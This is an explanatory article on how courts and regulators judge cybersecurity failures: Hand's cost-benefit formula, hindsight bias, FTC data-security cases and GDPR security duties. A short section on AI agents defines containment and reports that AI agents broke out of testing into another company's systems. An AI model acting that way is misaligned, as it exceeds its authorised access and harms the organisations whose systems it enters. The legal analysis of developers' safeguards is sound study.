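# Reasonable safeguards or preventable incidents: how regulators judge cybersecurity failures and AI agents that breach containment

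## What it means to judge an organisation by its safeguards

When a company loses its customers' data or an attacker gets into its network, a public authority can usually investigate and seek a penalty. Depending on the country and industry, this may be a data protection commissioner, a consumer protection agency or a financial regulator. The authority must mainly decide whether the organisation had adequate safeguards, meaning technical and organisational precautions such as access limits, monitoring, staff training and an incident plan. Since the summer of 2026, the same question has come up for companies that build artificial intelligence, because some of their systems left test environments and entered other organisations' computers.

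Whether the safeguards were adequate is a separate question from whether anyone could have stopped the incident. A hypothetical payroll company holds the bank details of 200,000 workers. Its administrators log in with a password and a physical security key. The company considered paying a team to watch its network overnight but decided it was too expensive. At 2 a.m. one Sunday, an attacker who has infected an administrator's laptop takes over a session the administrator left open and spends five hours copying the bank details.

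The company could have prevented the theft, because a night team would have seen the copying and cut the connection. Whether the company took reasonable care depends on other facts, chiefly how likely such a theft looked before that Sunday, how much harm it would do and what the team would have cost. Depending on those facts, the company either should have hired the team or was right to refuse, even though the theft was preventable.

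The answers can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the company had never bought the security keys. That would have been careless for a firm with so much financial data, but it would not have contributed to the theft, because keys protect the login and this attacker took over a session that was already open.

### Strict liability, negligence and penalties

Under strict liability, an organisation must answer for a harm regardless of the precautions it took. The payroll company would have to compensate the workers even if it had the best security in the country. Strict liability is the main legal form of outcome-based liability, and some economists favour it for dangerous activities because it makes whoever runs the activity bear the full cost. Under negligence, the company answers only if it failed to take the care a reasonable organisation would have taken in its position. Negligence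 is a rule of private lawsuits, but many of the statutes that regulators enforce apply the same idea by requiring "reasonable steps" or "appropriate measures". These statutes also call for a reasonableness test, meaning a judgment on whether the precautions were adequate to the risk that the organisation could have known of beforehand.

Under either rule, whether a breach was preventable does not by itself decide liability. A strictly liable company pays even if nothing could have stopped the breach, while a company judged in negligence may owe nothing even if one more purchase would have stopped it. The Australian state of New South Wales put the second point into law in its *Civil Liability Amendment (Personal Responsibility) Act 2002*, which says that the fact that a risk "could have been avoided by doing something in a different way" does not of itself create liability. This provision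 is still in force as section 5C of the state's *Civil Liability Act 2002*. Section 5B requires that the risk was foreseeable and more than insignificant, and that a reasonable person in the same position would have taken the precaution. Mondaq's *Section 5B(1) of the Civil Liability Act*, a lawyers' note on a case about failed lighting, concludes that a court may not turn a duty of reasonable care into a duty to avoid every risk by all affordable means. Few legal texts distinguish preventable harm from negligence so directly, but the Act governs claims for damages in one state, and privacy regulators work under other statutes.

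A regulator's penalty and a victim's claim for damages also require proof of different things. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) lists four things that a plaintiff suing for negligence in the United States must prove: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused damage, and the plaintiff suffered that damage. Damages go to the plaintiff and are based on the loss, while a penalty goes to the state and is meant to punish and deter. Often the regulator need only prove that the organisation failed in its duty. In Australia, a federal court imposed a penalty of A$5.8 million on a pathology company under a duty to take "reasonable steps", according to A&O Shearman's *Privacy Act wakeup call* (2025).

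This matters most for causation. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), a US legal research institute's proposal for how courts and agencies should judge data security, leaves causation and damages out of its test. It does not even require that a breach has occurred. In the payroll company example, a worker who sues over the missing security keys will lose, because the keys would not have stopped this attacker. A regulator that enforces a duty to keep reasonable security can still object to the missing keys, and could have done so a year before the theft. *Causation and Foreseeability*, a survey of the economic literature, treats two terms as basic here. Retrospective causation traces a harm back to the conduct that produced it, and prospective causation concerns the risk that conduct adds. The worker has to show retrospective causation, but prospective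 causation may be enough for the regulator.

### What a precaution has to be worth

The test of reasonable care that American lawyers cite most often comes from a shipping case. In January 1944, six barges broke away from a Manhattan pier after men from a tug had adjusted the mooring lines. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody told their crews it was leaking, because the bargee, the attendant responsible for the barge, had gone ashore the evening before. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended.

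Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, answered that no general rule could settle when a barge needs somebody aboard. The owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she does (L, for loss) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is liable if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L

Hand used the algebra to illustrate an idea and put no figures into it. He reasoned about how the quantities change with circumstances. A storm or a crowded harbour raises the danger, but a barge "must not be the bargee's prison", and he has to go ashore at times. Hand held only that, in a busy wartime harbour during the short days of January, the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had some excuse for being away. He left open whether the owner needed one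 at night. The owner bore a third of the loss from the sinking.

For security decisions the formula needs one refinement. An organisation rarely chooses between a precaution and none at all. It has some safeguards already and must decide on the next, so the right comparison is between the cost of that next safeguard and the part of the expected loss that it would remove. The Sedona Conference writes this as

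B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

where H is the magnitude of the harm, the subscript 1 marks the safeguards in place and the subscript 2 marks the alternative.

Suppose that a theft of the payroll company's data would do $10 million of harm, and that without security keys the chance of one is 4% a year. The keys cost $200,000 a year and bring the chance down to 1%. They remove three percentage points of risk:

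$10 million × (4% − 1%) = $300,000

The keys save more than they cost, so the company owes them. With the keys in place, the night team would cost a further $500,000 a year and bring the chance from 1% down to 0.5%:

$10 million × (1% − 0.5%) = $50,000

The company is not obliged to employ the team, because it would cost ten times what it would save. This holds even though the team would have stopped the theft on Sunday morning.

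The calculation has to treat each safeguard separately. Together, the keys and the team cost $700,000 and save $350,000, so a company that assessed only the whole package could wrongly reject the keys. The answer also changes with the figures, so a safeguard that a company reasonably declined one year can become obligatory the next. If the company held data whose theft would do more than $100 million of harm, it would have to hire the night team as well. If a supplier began selling equally effective automatic night monitoring for $40,000, the company would have to buy it, even if the attackers and the data had not changed.

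Each quantity depends on a decision about what to count. The Sedona Conference includes harm to other people as well as to the claimant, which matters because most of the loss from a data theft falls on the people in the database rather than on the company. But it counts only harm that the local law recognises, and American courts disagree about whether distress or loss of privacy qualifies. Where these harms don't qualify, H is smaller and the law requires less of the company. Burden includes not only the price of the product but also slower work and any new risks the safeguard creates. Encrypting traffic between two computers, for example, protects the data but can also conceal an attack. New South Wales adds the social utility of the risky activity to the balance. It also has courts count the burden of guarding against similar risks for which the same defendant is responsible, so a payroll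 company with forty offices would have to count the cost of the night team for all of them.

For cheap controls, asking whether a breach was preventable gives the same answer as asking whether the organisation's safeguards were unreasonable. datenschutz notizen's *Preventable data breaches* describes how attackers broke into DPP, a British law firm, by guessing the password of an old administrator account. The account belonged to a case management system the firm had stopped using, but it still had unrestricted privileges across the network, and nobody was monitoring it. The attackers took about 32 gigabytes of data. The article reports that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found the breach preventable because the missing measures were "straightforward" and the firm could have put them in place beforehand "at minimal cost". That reasoning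 is about B, the burden of taking the precaution. When B is close to zero, almost any real risk makes the precaution obligatory, so the word "preventable" is misleading only when the missing safeguard was expensive.

### Common practice as evidence

Few organisations can estimate P reliably, so a natural substitute is to ask what other organisations do. Hand had addressed this appeal to common practice fifteen years before the barge case.

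In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale came up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. The weather bureau broadcast two forecasts a day, and the evening one had predicted stronger winds. Neither master heard it, because the radio sets on board, which were the masters' own property, did not work. Only one towing line routinely equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say with some justification that it had done what most of the trade did.

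In *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) still held the tugs liable. A working radio cost little and would have received the forecast. He wrote that common prudence is usually reasonable prudence, but that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts ultimately decide what the law requires. Later lawyers quote this as a general rule that custom is no defence, but the case did not require so broad a rule. Hand found that the trade had no settled custom about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. He reasoned that where some operators had thought a device necessary, a court could at least say that they were right.

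Custom is therefore evidence, but it counts more against a defendant that departed from it than for one that followed it. The Sedona Conference builds this asymmetry into its proposal. If a claimant shows that the industry generally used a control and the organisation did not, the organisation has to justify the gap. It can argue that the custom was unwise, show that its own risks were different or smaller, point to an alternative that worked at least as well, or prove that the control would have cost as much as it was worth. An organisation can also cite its compliance with custom in its defence, but this carries less weight because the entire industry may have lagged behind what was reasonable.

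Regulators use custom in the same way. The British utility South Staffordshire Water lost the personal details of more than 600,000 customers and employees. According to Business Age's *Why the ICO's crackdown on South Staffordshire Water is a warning*, the company was monitoring only 5 percent of its computer systems. The ICO described the missing steps as "established, widely understood and effective controls". If other companies have long used a control, they have presumably found it affordable, and the risk it addresses was known. Custom therefore gives regulators considerable indirect evidence about B and P without requiring them to estimate either.

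The court in *The T.J. Hooper* also had evidence that four other tows had taken shelter because of the milder morning forecast, before anybody knew that a gale was coming. Hand remarked that courts do not often see what impartial experts did in the same circumstances.

### Judging after the event

Such evidence is valuable because everyone who judges a security incident already knows how it ended. The law requires them to ignore that knowledge, and *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two biases that lead them to fail. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome look more predictable than it was, so people overestimate P. Outcome bias leads people to skip the calculation and assume that whoever caused an accident must have been careless.

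Kamin and Rachlinski measured the effect on a negligence judgment. They showed 76 Stanford undergraduates a slide show, with a half-hour recording, about a city with a new drawbridge. In winter, when no boats used the river, the city could keep a bridge operator on duty in case ice or debris dammed the water under the bridge. The operator would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cause $1 million in damage. Under Hand's formula, the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. The instructions gave the students this threshold, so the only number they had to estimate was the probability of a flood.

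Of the students, 25 heard a recording of a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard a trial in which a bakery was suing the city, which had not hired anyone, after the river flooded in the first winter. Both groups heard almost word for word the same testimony from the same actors, and the judge told the trial group to estimate the probability of a flood from what the city knew when it made its decision. In the hearing group, 24% thought the city should hire the operator, while 57% of the trial group found the city liable for not doing so.

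The judge also warned about half of the trial group that hindsight is always clear and asked them to think of all the ways events might have gone differently. The warning made little difference, as 56% of the students who received it found the city liable, against 58% of those who didn't. Kamin and Rachlinski note that the earlier studies in which people did overcome the bias had required them to state reasons for other outcomes, whereas the judge only asked the students to imagine such outcomes.

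The experiment was small, and its participants were students who decided alone, without deliberating as a jury would. They received no instruction on the burden of proof, which Kamin and Rachlinski concede may have enlarged the effect. A trial may also make people more inclined to assign blame than a planning meeting does. The gap does not prove that the foresight group was right, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialised. These limits do not help a defendant much, because the people who judge it are supposed to consider how things looked beforehand, but they already know what happened.

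Hindsight bias can reverse the result in the payroll example. Before the theft, the night team would have halved a 1% yearly risk, for an expected saving of $50,000. An investigator looking back may put that risk at 12%. Halving it would then appear to save $600,000, so a safeguard that cost ten times its worth now looks like one the company was negligent to refuse. An investigator who asks only whether the theft was preventable can fault the company even without overestimating the risk. That question ignores both the probability of a breach (P) and the cost of the safeguard (B), and after almost any breach somebody can name a control that would have worked. If penalties followed from the answer, organisations would have reason to buy safeguards that cost far more than they are worth, which is the overspending that Kamin and Rachlinski predict for a legal system affected by hindsight bias.

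A regulator can still take the breach into account, because an outcome is sometimes evidence about the earlier risk or the quality of the decision. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never worked out systematically when this is so. Suppose a regulator knows only that a company is equally likely to be careful, with a 1% yearly risk of a breach, or careless, with a 4% risk. After a breach, the odds that the company is careless are four to one. Those odds are a sound reason to open an investigation but a poor basis for concluding it, because the investigator can examine the company's actual safeguards, and once those are known, the fact that a breach occurred adds little.

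Evidence from before the incident is the better protection. A company's own risk assessment, a warning from a supplier, the price of the control that year and the behaviour of comparable firms show what the risk looked like at the time. This evidence can hurt a company as easily as help it. If the payroll company had rated the night-time risk at 12% in an internal memo, its defence would fail. A regulator can also inspect organisations that have had no incident, where no known outcome can influence its judgement.

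### AI agents and containment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a terminal or other software. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes the usual design, in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, is joined to modules that let it act. A single instruction can then set off web searches, new code and further agents for parts of the job, with no person approving each step. Containment means the technical limits and monitoring that are supposed to keep an agent inside the systems and actions it is authorised to use. An agent breaches containment when it acts on systems outside those limits, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The law treats an agent as property, so nobody can sue or fine it, and any responsibility has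 to rest with people and companies, whether the developer that built and trained the model or the deployer that put it to use. *Operational Agency* argues that the agent's independence obscures the foreseeability and intent on which the usual legal doctrines depend, and proposes that courts look at the system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the standard of care. Courts would then be judging safeguards again, but with less experience to measure them against. Tug owners had generations of storms to learn from and network administrators have decades of break-ins, whereas a developer testing a new model has little history from which to estimate P. Limiting the agent's tools also adds to the developer's B, because the test then reveals less.

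### The claim that enforcement has shifted

Older law gives some reason to doubt that regulators ever penalised breaches without asking about care. Hand was asking about precautions in 1932, and the US Federal Trade Commission was already asking whether a risk was well known or reasonably foreseeable, according to a commissioner's 2014 remarks cited by the Sedona Conference. A common account of recent enforcement assumes there was such a time, because it holds that regulators used to punish organisations for having suffered a breach and now ask what they had done to avoid one.

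Alternatively, the test may have stayed the same while the care it demands has increased. Bloch, Guyot and Coote (2025), who practise law in Australia, write in *How to manage cyber risk in 2026* that regulators and courts there expect far more than frameworks and checklists, and that an organisation's security has to keep pace with growing risks. This fits a rising standard at least as well as a new kind of test. Regulators' vocabulary will not settle the matter, since "preventable" can mean only that a control was cheap. Better evidence would be what the regulator had to prove in each case, and whether any organisation that suffered a serious breach despite sound safeguards avoided a penalty.

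## The US Federal Trade Commission and reasonable data security

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has brought data security cases since 2002. Special statutes cover financial institutions, children's websites and a few other areas. For most other companies, the FTC relies on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which does not mention computers but prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce."

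Congress deliberately left the word "unfair" undefined when it drafted the Act in 1914. A Senate committee considered listing the forbidden practices but decided that if it listed twenty, businesses could invent others. The Third Circuit's *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), a federal appeals court decision on hotel data, traces how the word later acquired a narrower meaning. Congress extended the Act to protect consumers in 1938. In the 1970s the FTC used its power so broadly, in a campaign against advertising to children, that Congress refused to fund it and the agency shut down for several days. The FTC narrowed its test in 1980, and Congress wrote that test into Section 5(n) in 1994.

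### Unfairness and deception

Under Section 5(n), the FTC may call a practice unfair only if

- the practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers,
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided the injury themselves, and
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

In a data security case, the injury is typically card fraud, identity theft or the time people spend dealing with them. The statute covers "likely" injury, so the FTC can act before a theft occurs, but it must still show that injury is actual or likely. In 2000 it acknowledged that it could not use Section 5 to make every company adopt a full set of privacy policies, because companies that only collected information had not yet hurt anyone.

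The easiest element to settle is usually whether consumers could have avoided the injury, because a hotel guest, for example, cannot inspect the hotel's network before handing over a credit card.

The comparison of harm with benefits matters most. Weak security benefits consumers only because it costs less and the company may pass on the saving, so the FTC has to compare the harm with the cost of better protection. The Third Circuit described this as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the probability and expected size of the harm, at a given level of security, against the cost to consumers of stronger security. These are nearly the same quantities as in Hand's formula, although Hand considered the burden on the barge owner, while the statute considers benefits to consumers and competition.

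The FTC can also charge a company with deception if it made false claims about its security, and this charge does not require a cost-benefit comparison. The FTC often has to address reasonableness anyway, because companies word their promises carefully. Wyndham's privacy policy, for example, promised "commercially reasonable efforts", and to prove such a promise false the FTC has to show that the efforts were unreasonable. Specific promises expose a company to more liability. A company that tells customers it encrypts their data when it does not has deceived them, even if encryption would have cost more than it was worth.

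### The 2014 statement

When the FTC announced its fiftieth data security settlement on 31 January 2014, it also explained how it judges companies' data security. The *Commission Statement Marking the FTC's 50th Data Security Settlement* (2014) calls reasonableness the "touchstone" of the FTC's approach. What is reasonable depends on the amount and sensitivity of the consumer information a company holds, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of the available tools. The FTC said that it does not require perfect security, and that "the mere fact that a breach occurred" does not mean a company has violated the law.

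This is strong evidence against the claim that US enforcement has shifted. The commissioners presented reasonableness as the basis of a programme that was then twelve years old. The statute is further evidence, since the 1994 text does not let the FTC infer unfairness from injury alone.

The statement is still an agency's description of its own record. A list of settlements includes only the companies the FTC chose to pursue, so it can't show how many others suffered a breach despite good security and were not pursued. The FTC's complaints are a better check, because they show what it thought it had to allege. In 2006, eight years before the statement, its complaint against CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, already addressed precautions and their cost. It alleged that the company had failed to adopt "simple, low-cost and readily available defenses" against commonly known or reasonably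 foreseeable attacks.

### Wyndham and fair notice

The programme met little resistance in court in its first decade because nearly every company settled. Wyndham Worldwide, which licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels, contested the FTC's case. Each hotel kept guests' names, addresses and card details on its own system, and Wyndham connected those systems to its corporate network in Phoenix, Arizona.

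Hackers broke into Wyndham's network three times. In April 2008 they entered through a hotel in Phoenix, guessed their way into an administrator's account and took unencrypted information on more than 500,000 accounts. In March 2009 they came back through another administrator's account and collected the card details of about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. The FTC alleged that Wyndham did not notice for two months, until customers complained of fraudulent charges. In late 2009 the hackers took the card details of another 69,000 people from 28 hotels, and Wyndham learned of it only when a card company received complaints. The FTC put the fraud losses at at least $10.6 million.

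According to the FTC's complaint, Wyndham let hotels store card details in readable text and connect servers that still had their default passwords. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the software's developer. Another hotel's operating system had gone without a security update for over three years. Wyndham had no firewall at critical points between the hotels, its own network and the internet. It also kept such a poor inventory of connected computers that it could not trace the source of at least one attack.

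Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case before any trial, so the judges took these allegations as true without deciding whether they were. Wyndham argued that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when the business is itself a victim of crime. The judges found no authority for this. A company can be liable for a foreseeable harm even when someone else commits the crime, and Wyndham had not claimed that the intrusions were unforeseeable. Wyndham also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for failing to clear up banana peels. The judges replied that a supermarket that left out so many peels that 619,000 customers fell would hardly deserve immunity.

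Wyndham's more serious argument was that it had not received fair notice. The US Constitution does not allow the government to punish people under a law too vague for them to know what it forbids, and Wyndham said it was entitled to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. Courts apply that strict standard when they defer to an agency's reading of the law, because the agency may choose a harsher reading than the best one and its choice is harder to predict. But Wyndham had insisted seven times during the case that no FTC interpretation deserved deference. The judges therefore reasoned that if they were to interpret the statute themselves, Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute means. A civil law regulating business fails that test only when it is so vague that it sets no standard at all.

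The judges found the cost-benefit test in Section 5(n) clear enough to give Wyndham fair notice. They conceded that some cases would be borderline but saw no sign that this was one. The FTC had accused Wyndham of using no firewalls at certain critical points and no encryption for certain files, rather than weak ones. An FTC guide for businesses from 2007 had advised against many of the same practices, and all five groups of allegations in the CardSystems complaint closely matched allegations in the one against Wyndham.

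The judges also gave weight to the repeated attacks. After the second, they wrote, it should have been "painfully clear" to Wyndham that a court could find its security inadequate. Using an earlier attack in this way avoids the problem of hindsight, because Wyndham already knew about the first break-in by March 2009. That break-in made another more likely, especially as the hackers used similar methods each time and the FTC alleged that Wyndham had not checked its network for the malware from the earlier attack.

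The ruling established only that the FTC could bring the case and that Wyndham had enough notice to face it. The court left "for another day" whether Wyndham's security was in fact unreasonable.

### LabMD and the order nobody could enforce

Three years later, another appeals court also considered vagueness, but in the FTC's order to a company that had lost its case.

LabMD was a laboratory that tested for cancer. In 2005 its billing manager had LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on her computer against company policy, and she had set her "My Documents" folder to be shared. Between July 2007 and May 2008 the folder contained a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and laboratory test codes of 9,300 people. LimeWire's network had two to five million users at any given time. In February 2008 Tiversa, a data security company, downloaded the file,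 and it later offered to sell LabMD its help. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the FTC.

The FTC's administrative judge dismissed the case because the agency's lawyers had not proved that weak security had caused substantial injury or was likely to. The commissioners overruled him in 2016. They held that disclosing the file was itself an injury to privacy, and that leaving it open to millions of strangers was likely to cause further injury. They ordered LabMD, which had by then gone out of business, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

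In *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Tjoflat wrote the Eleventh Circuit's decision to cancel that order. He identified the common law of negligence as the apparent source of the FTC's standard and assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's carelessness counted as an unfair practice. He objected to the remedy. Suppose the FTC later accuses LabMD of violating the order because its programme lacks some measure x, and the two sides' experts disagree about whether a reasonable programme needs x. The order gives the judge no basis for deciding which expert is right, so the FTC cannot prove a violation by the "clear and convincing" evidence that contempt of court requires. If the judge sides with the FTC anyway, he has in effect added x to the order. The FTC can then return for y and z, until the court is managing the company's security.

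*11th Circuit Issues LabMD Decision*, a commentary on JD Supra, calls this unconvincing because judges and juries in negligence cases routinely choose between rival experts on the standard of care. The comparison is fair for liability, and the court did not reject it there. But contempt requires stronger proof than an ordinary negligence claim. It also punishes a company for disobeying an order, so the company must have been able to understand beforehand what the order required. In a negligence case, the court can decide what care required for the first time after the accident.

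This distinction also makes the two appeals court rulings compatible. A writer at TeachPrivacy, a privacy and security blog, observed that the Eleventh Circuit had seemingly avoided a conflict with *Wyndham* by sidestepping the question of unfairness. The FTC can still accuse a company of unreasonable security under a general standard, but any order telling the company what to do next must be specific.

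### Illuminate Education

The FTC's recent case against Illuminate Education shows both stages. Illuminate sells software that schools use to record attendance, grades, behaviour and learning needs, and it has claimed that more than 17 million students rely on it. On 27 December 2021 an intruder logged into its cloud storage with the access keys of an employee who had left in April 2018. Nobody had cancelled the keys, which still gave administrator rights. The intruder created a new account that bypassed the second login check, copied 787 database backups and went unnoticed for 13 days, until several of Illuminate's websites stopped working. The backups contained information on more than 10.1 million students, including records of disabilities, disciplinary incidents and homelessness. Illuminate paid a ransom but did not get all of the data back.

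The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* lists failures that the agency says were together unreasonable. Illuminate stored student data unencrypted, did not remove inactive accounts, did not enforce multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) on its cloud services, and lacked effective monitoring. It had no incident response plan until November 2022 at the earliest. It also kept records it had no use for, including data from about 2011 to 2013 belonging to a former customer, a New York school district. In the cost-benefit comparison, deleting old records reduces the size of the loss from a breach, while a stronger login reduces the probability of one.

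The most telling evidence dates from before the breach. In January 2020 an outside firm assessed Illuminate's security, graded it C and warned about weak access controls. A year later the same firm found that Illuminate had not fixed them. Because of these reports, the FTC could argue that the risk had been foreseeable without relying on the theft as evidence.

As part of the cost-benefit element, the FTC alleges that Illuminate could have avoided or reduced the harm through "readily available, and relatively low-cost, measures" such as encryption, regular access reviews and working alerts. Any one of these, it says, would probably have prevented or limited the breach. The complaint gives no prices. The claim is easy to believe for cancelling a former employee's keys, which costs almost nothing, but less certain for encryption, since an intruder with administrator's rights can sometimes decrypt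 the data he takes. No court tested the allegations, because Illuminate settled without admitting or denying them.

The wording closely follows the CardSystems complaint of 2006. For two decades the FTC has asked whether companies lacked cheap, available defences, but the defences it expects have changed. It faulted CardSystems for weak passwords and Illuminate for lacking a second login check. For the FTC at least, the record fits a rising standard of care much better than a new kind of test.

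Illuminate's failures also supported two deception charges. It had told schools that it took reasonable security measures, and it had promised to notify some districts in New York and Connecticut of any breach within 24 or 48 hours. Most schools heard nothing until at least March 2022, and in October 2023 Illuminate identified nearly 387,000 more students whose data the intruder had taken. The notice charge can be decided without judging what was reasonable, because the company had promised a deadline and missed it.

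### What the FTC now orders

Bloomberg Government's *FTC Orders Ed Tech Firm to Secure Data After Student Data Breach* (2025) reported the proposed settlement with Illuminate Education on 1 December 2025. The settlement was a consent order, which binds a company to stated conduct. After public comments, the FTC approved a modified version 2–0, and it issued the final order on 5 June 2026. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, had asked for tighter limits on what Illuminate may keep. It wrote in *FTC Finalizes Settlement with Illuminate Education* (2026) that the modified version incorporated many of its recommendations.

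The final order in *In the Matter of Illuminate Education, Inc* is far more specific than the one that the Eleventh Circuit cancelled.

| | LabMD order (2016) | Illuminate order (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | A programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information | A programme that protects personal information and includes at least the listed measures |
| Encryption | No mention | Required for databases of personal information, at rest and in transit over external networks |
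| Staff logins | No mention | Multifactor authentication that resists phishing, without codes sent by telephone or text message |
| Departed staff | No mention | Access ends within 30 days |
| Testing | "Regular testing or monitoring" | Vulnerability scans every four months and a simulated attack every year |
| Outside assessment | Every two years for 20 years | Every two years for 10 years, without relying primarily on management's word |

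If Illuminate leaves a former employee's account open for two months, a judge can find a violation without hearing any experts. The change fits the *LabMD* ruling, though two orders are too few to show that the ruling caused it. Some requirements still call for judgement. Illuminate must use "strong" passwords, fix serious vulnerabilities in a "timely" way and choose further safeguards according to the sensitivity of the data and the likelihood of the risk. A dispute over one of those terms could lead to the same contest between experts that Judge Tjoflat described.

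The order does not fine Illuminate because of how Section 5 works. As Tjoflat explained, a successful case ends in an order or an injunction, and the FTC can seek a civil penalty or a contempt sanction only if the company then disobeys. The order lasts ten years, and the term restarts if the FTC goes to court over a violation. The FTC's longstanding policy had been twenty years, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington.

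### Illusory Systems

At about the same time, the FTC proposed another ten-year order, against Illusory Systems, for a failure that had little in common with Illuminate's. The company, trading as Nomad, ran a "bridge" that let people move cryptocurrency between blockchains. A customer sent assets to the bridge, which locked them and issued tokens of equal value on the other blockchain. In June 2022 the company released new code with a serious flaw. Hackers began to exploit it on 1 August and took almost everything in the bridge, worth about $186 million according to the FTC.

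Illuminate had ignored written warnings for nearly two years, whereas Illusory had introduced its flaw less than two months before the attack, while responding to a security audit. Even careful programmers make mistakes, so the flaw alone would be poor evidence of carelessness. The FTC instead alleged that Illusory had failed to use secure coding practices, had no process for handling vulnerability reports, and had not adopted widely known technologies that might have limited the losses. It also charged Illusory with deception because the company had advertised its services as "security-first".

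The size of the possible loss helps the FTC's case more than the flaw does. With $186 million in the bridge, a precaution that lowered the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point would have been worth $1.86 million, enough to pay for a good deal of testing. The proposed order also reflects that nobody could reverse the transfers. Inside Privacy reports that Illusory would need a way to quickly pause or limit any system that allows irrevocable actions if the system behaves unexpectedly. This would limit the losses from flaws that weren't caught beforehand.

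Illusory would also have to return to customers any stolen assets it had recovered but not yet given back. Under strict liability, it would owe them the whole loss. CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack* quotes the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau as saying that the Act requires "reasonable security measures", which matches how the duty was described in 2014.

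### Learning the standard from settlements

Critics object that companies can learn what those measures are only from settlements. After the *Wyndham* ruling, Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham Part I* (2015), a law firm's note to clients, advised companies to adapt their security to the consent orders, frameworks and guidelines that outline what is reasonable. Yet the judges in that case thought consent orders "of little use" for working out what is reasonable, because they involve no admission of liability and deal with what one company must do in future. Mondaq's *FTC's Illuminate Education Order Serves as a Data Deletion Reminder* still treats the Illuminate order as a list of what the FTC currently considers reasonable. That probably overstates what the law requires of other companies, since the FTC wrote the order for a company it accused of years of neglect.

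Complaints are more informative, but in them the FTC typically alleges that a set of failures was unreasonable "taken together", so a company that has fixed half of them cannot tell whether it has done enough. The *Wyndham* judges showed some sympathy for companies. They asked the FTC's lawyer how a business in 2008 would have known to read the agency's complaints, and he answered only that a careful general counsel pays attention to what the FTC is doing.

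The FTC's defence is that any fixed list would soon be out of date. The commissioners wrote in the 2014 statement that reasonable security is a continuous process of assessing risks and that no single programme suits every company. An earlier rule, for example, might have required a second login check and accepted a code sent by text message, which the Illuminate order now prohibits. A company that followed such a rule would have a legal defence even though its login was weak. A list would also have to suit both a small clinic and a business with millions of students' records. The Supreme Court has accepted this kind of reasoning in general, allowing agencies to develop standards case by case where a general rule would be of little use.

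This argument is good against a complete and permanent list, but weaker against a short list of minimum controls that the FTC would update every few years, with the reasonableness test covering the rest. The Illuminate order already has that structure for one company, and the FTC's 2007 guide was such a list without legal force. The FTC can write rules that define specific unfair practices, although the procedure is burdensome. Some states go further by offering a safe harbour, which protects a company from some liability if it followed a named standard.

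The lack of a list of required safeguards did little harm to Wyndham or Illuminate, since neither "micros" as a password nor an administrator's keys that still worked more than three years after their owner had left would have been acceptable under any plausible standard. The uncertainty mainly affects companies with decent but incomplete security and those with new technology. Wyndham could have compared its network with CardSystems', but the AI developers in the inquiry the FTC opened in 2026 are unlikely to find so close a precedent.

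## The Bulgarian tax agency breach and the burden of proof in Europe

When the FTC accuses a company of unreasonable security, the agency must prove it. When a person in the European Union sues over a data breach, the organisation that held the data must prove that its security was adequate. The standard of care differs little between the two systems, so the European cases show how much the burden of proof matters on its own.

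### Articles 24 and 32

The European standard comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018. Britain kept almost the same text when it left the EU. Under the GDPR, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor is a company that handles the data on the controller's behalf.

Article 24 requires a controller to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures", to update them where necessary, and to be able to demonstrate that it complies with the regulation. Article 32 applies this duty to security and binds processors as well. They must ensure "a level of security appropriate to the risk", taking into account

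- the state of the art,
- the costs of implementation,
- the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and
- the likelihood and severity of the risk to people's rights and freedoms.

The article mentions encryption, the ability to restore data after an incident and regular testing, but requires each only where it is appropriate.

Hand's three quantities all appear in this list, as likelihood (P), severity (L) and the cost of implementation (B). The state of the art raises the duty as better tools appear, and the nature of the processing matters mostly because a stolen health record can do more harm than an email address stolen from a newsletter list. Unlike Hand's formula, the list gives no rule for combining the factors, so a court could require a safeguard that costs somewhat more than the loss it would avert. The relevant risk is to the people in the database, and it includes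 non-material damage as well as financial loss.

### A claim for 1,000 leva

On 15 July 2019, Bulgarian media reported that someone had broken into the computers of the National Revenue Agency, the country's tax authority, and that personal data taken from them was online. The breach affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued.

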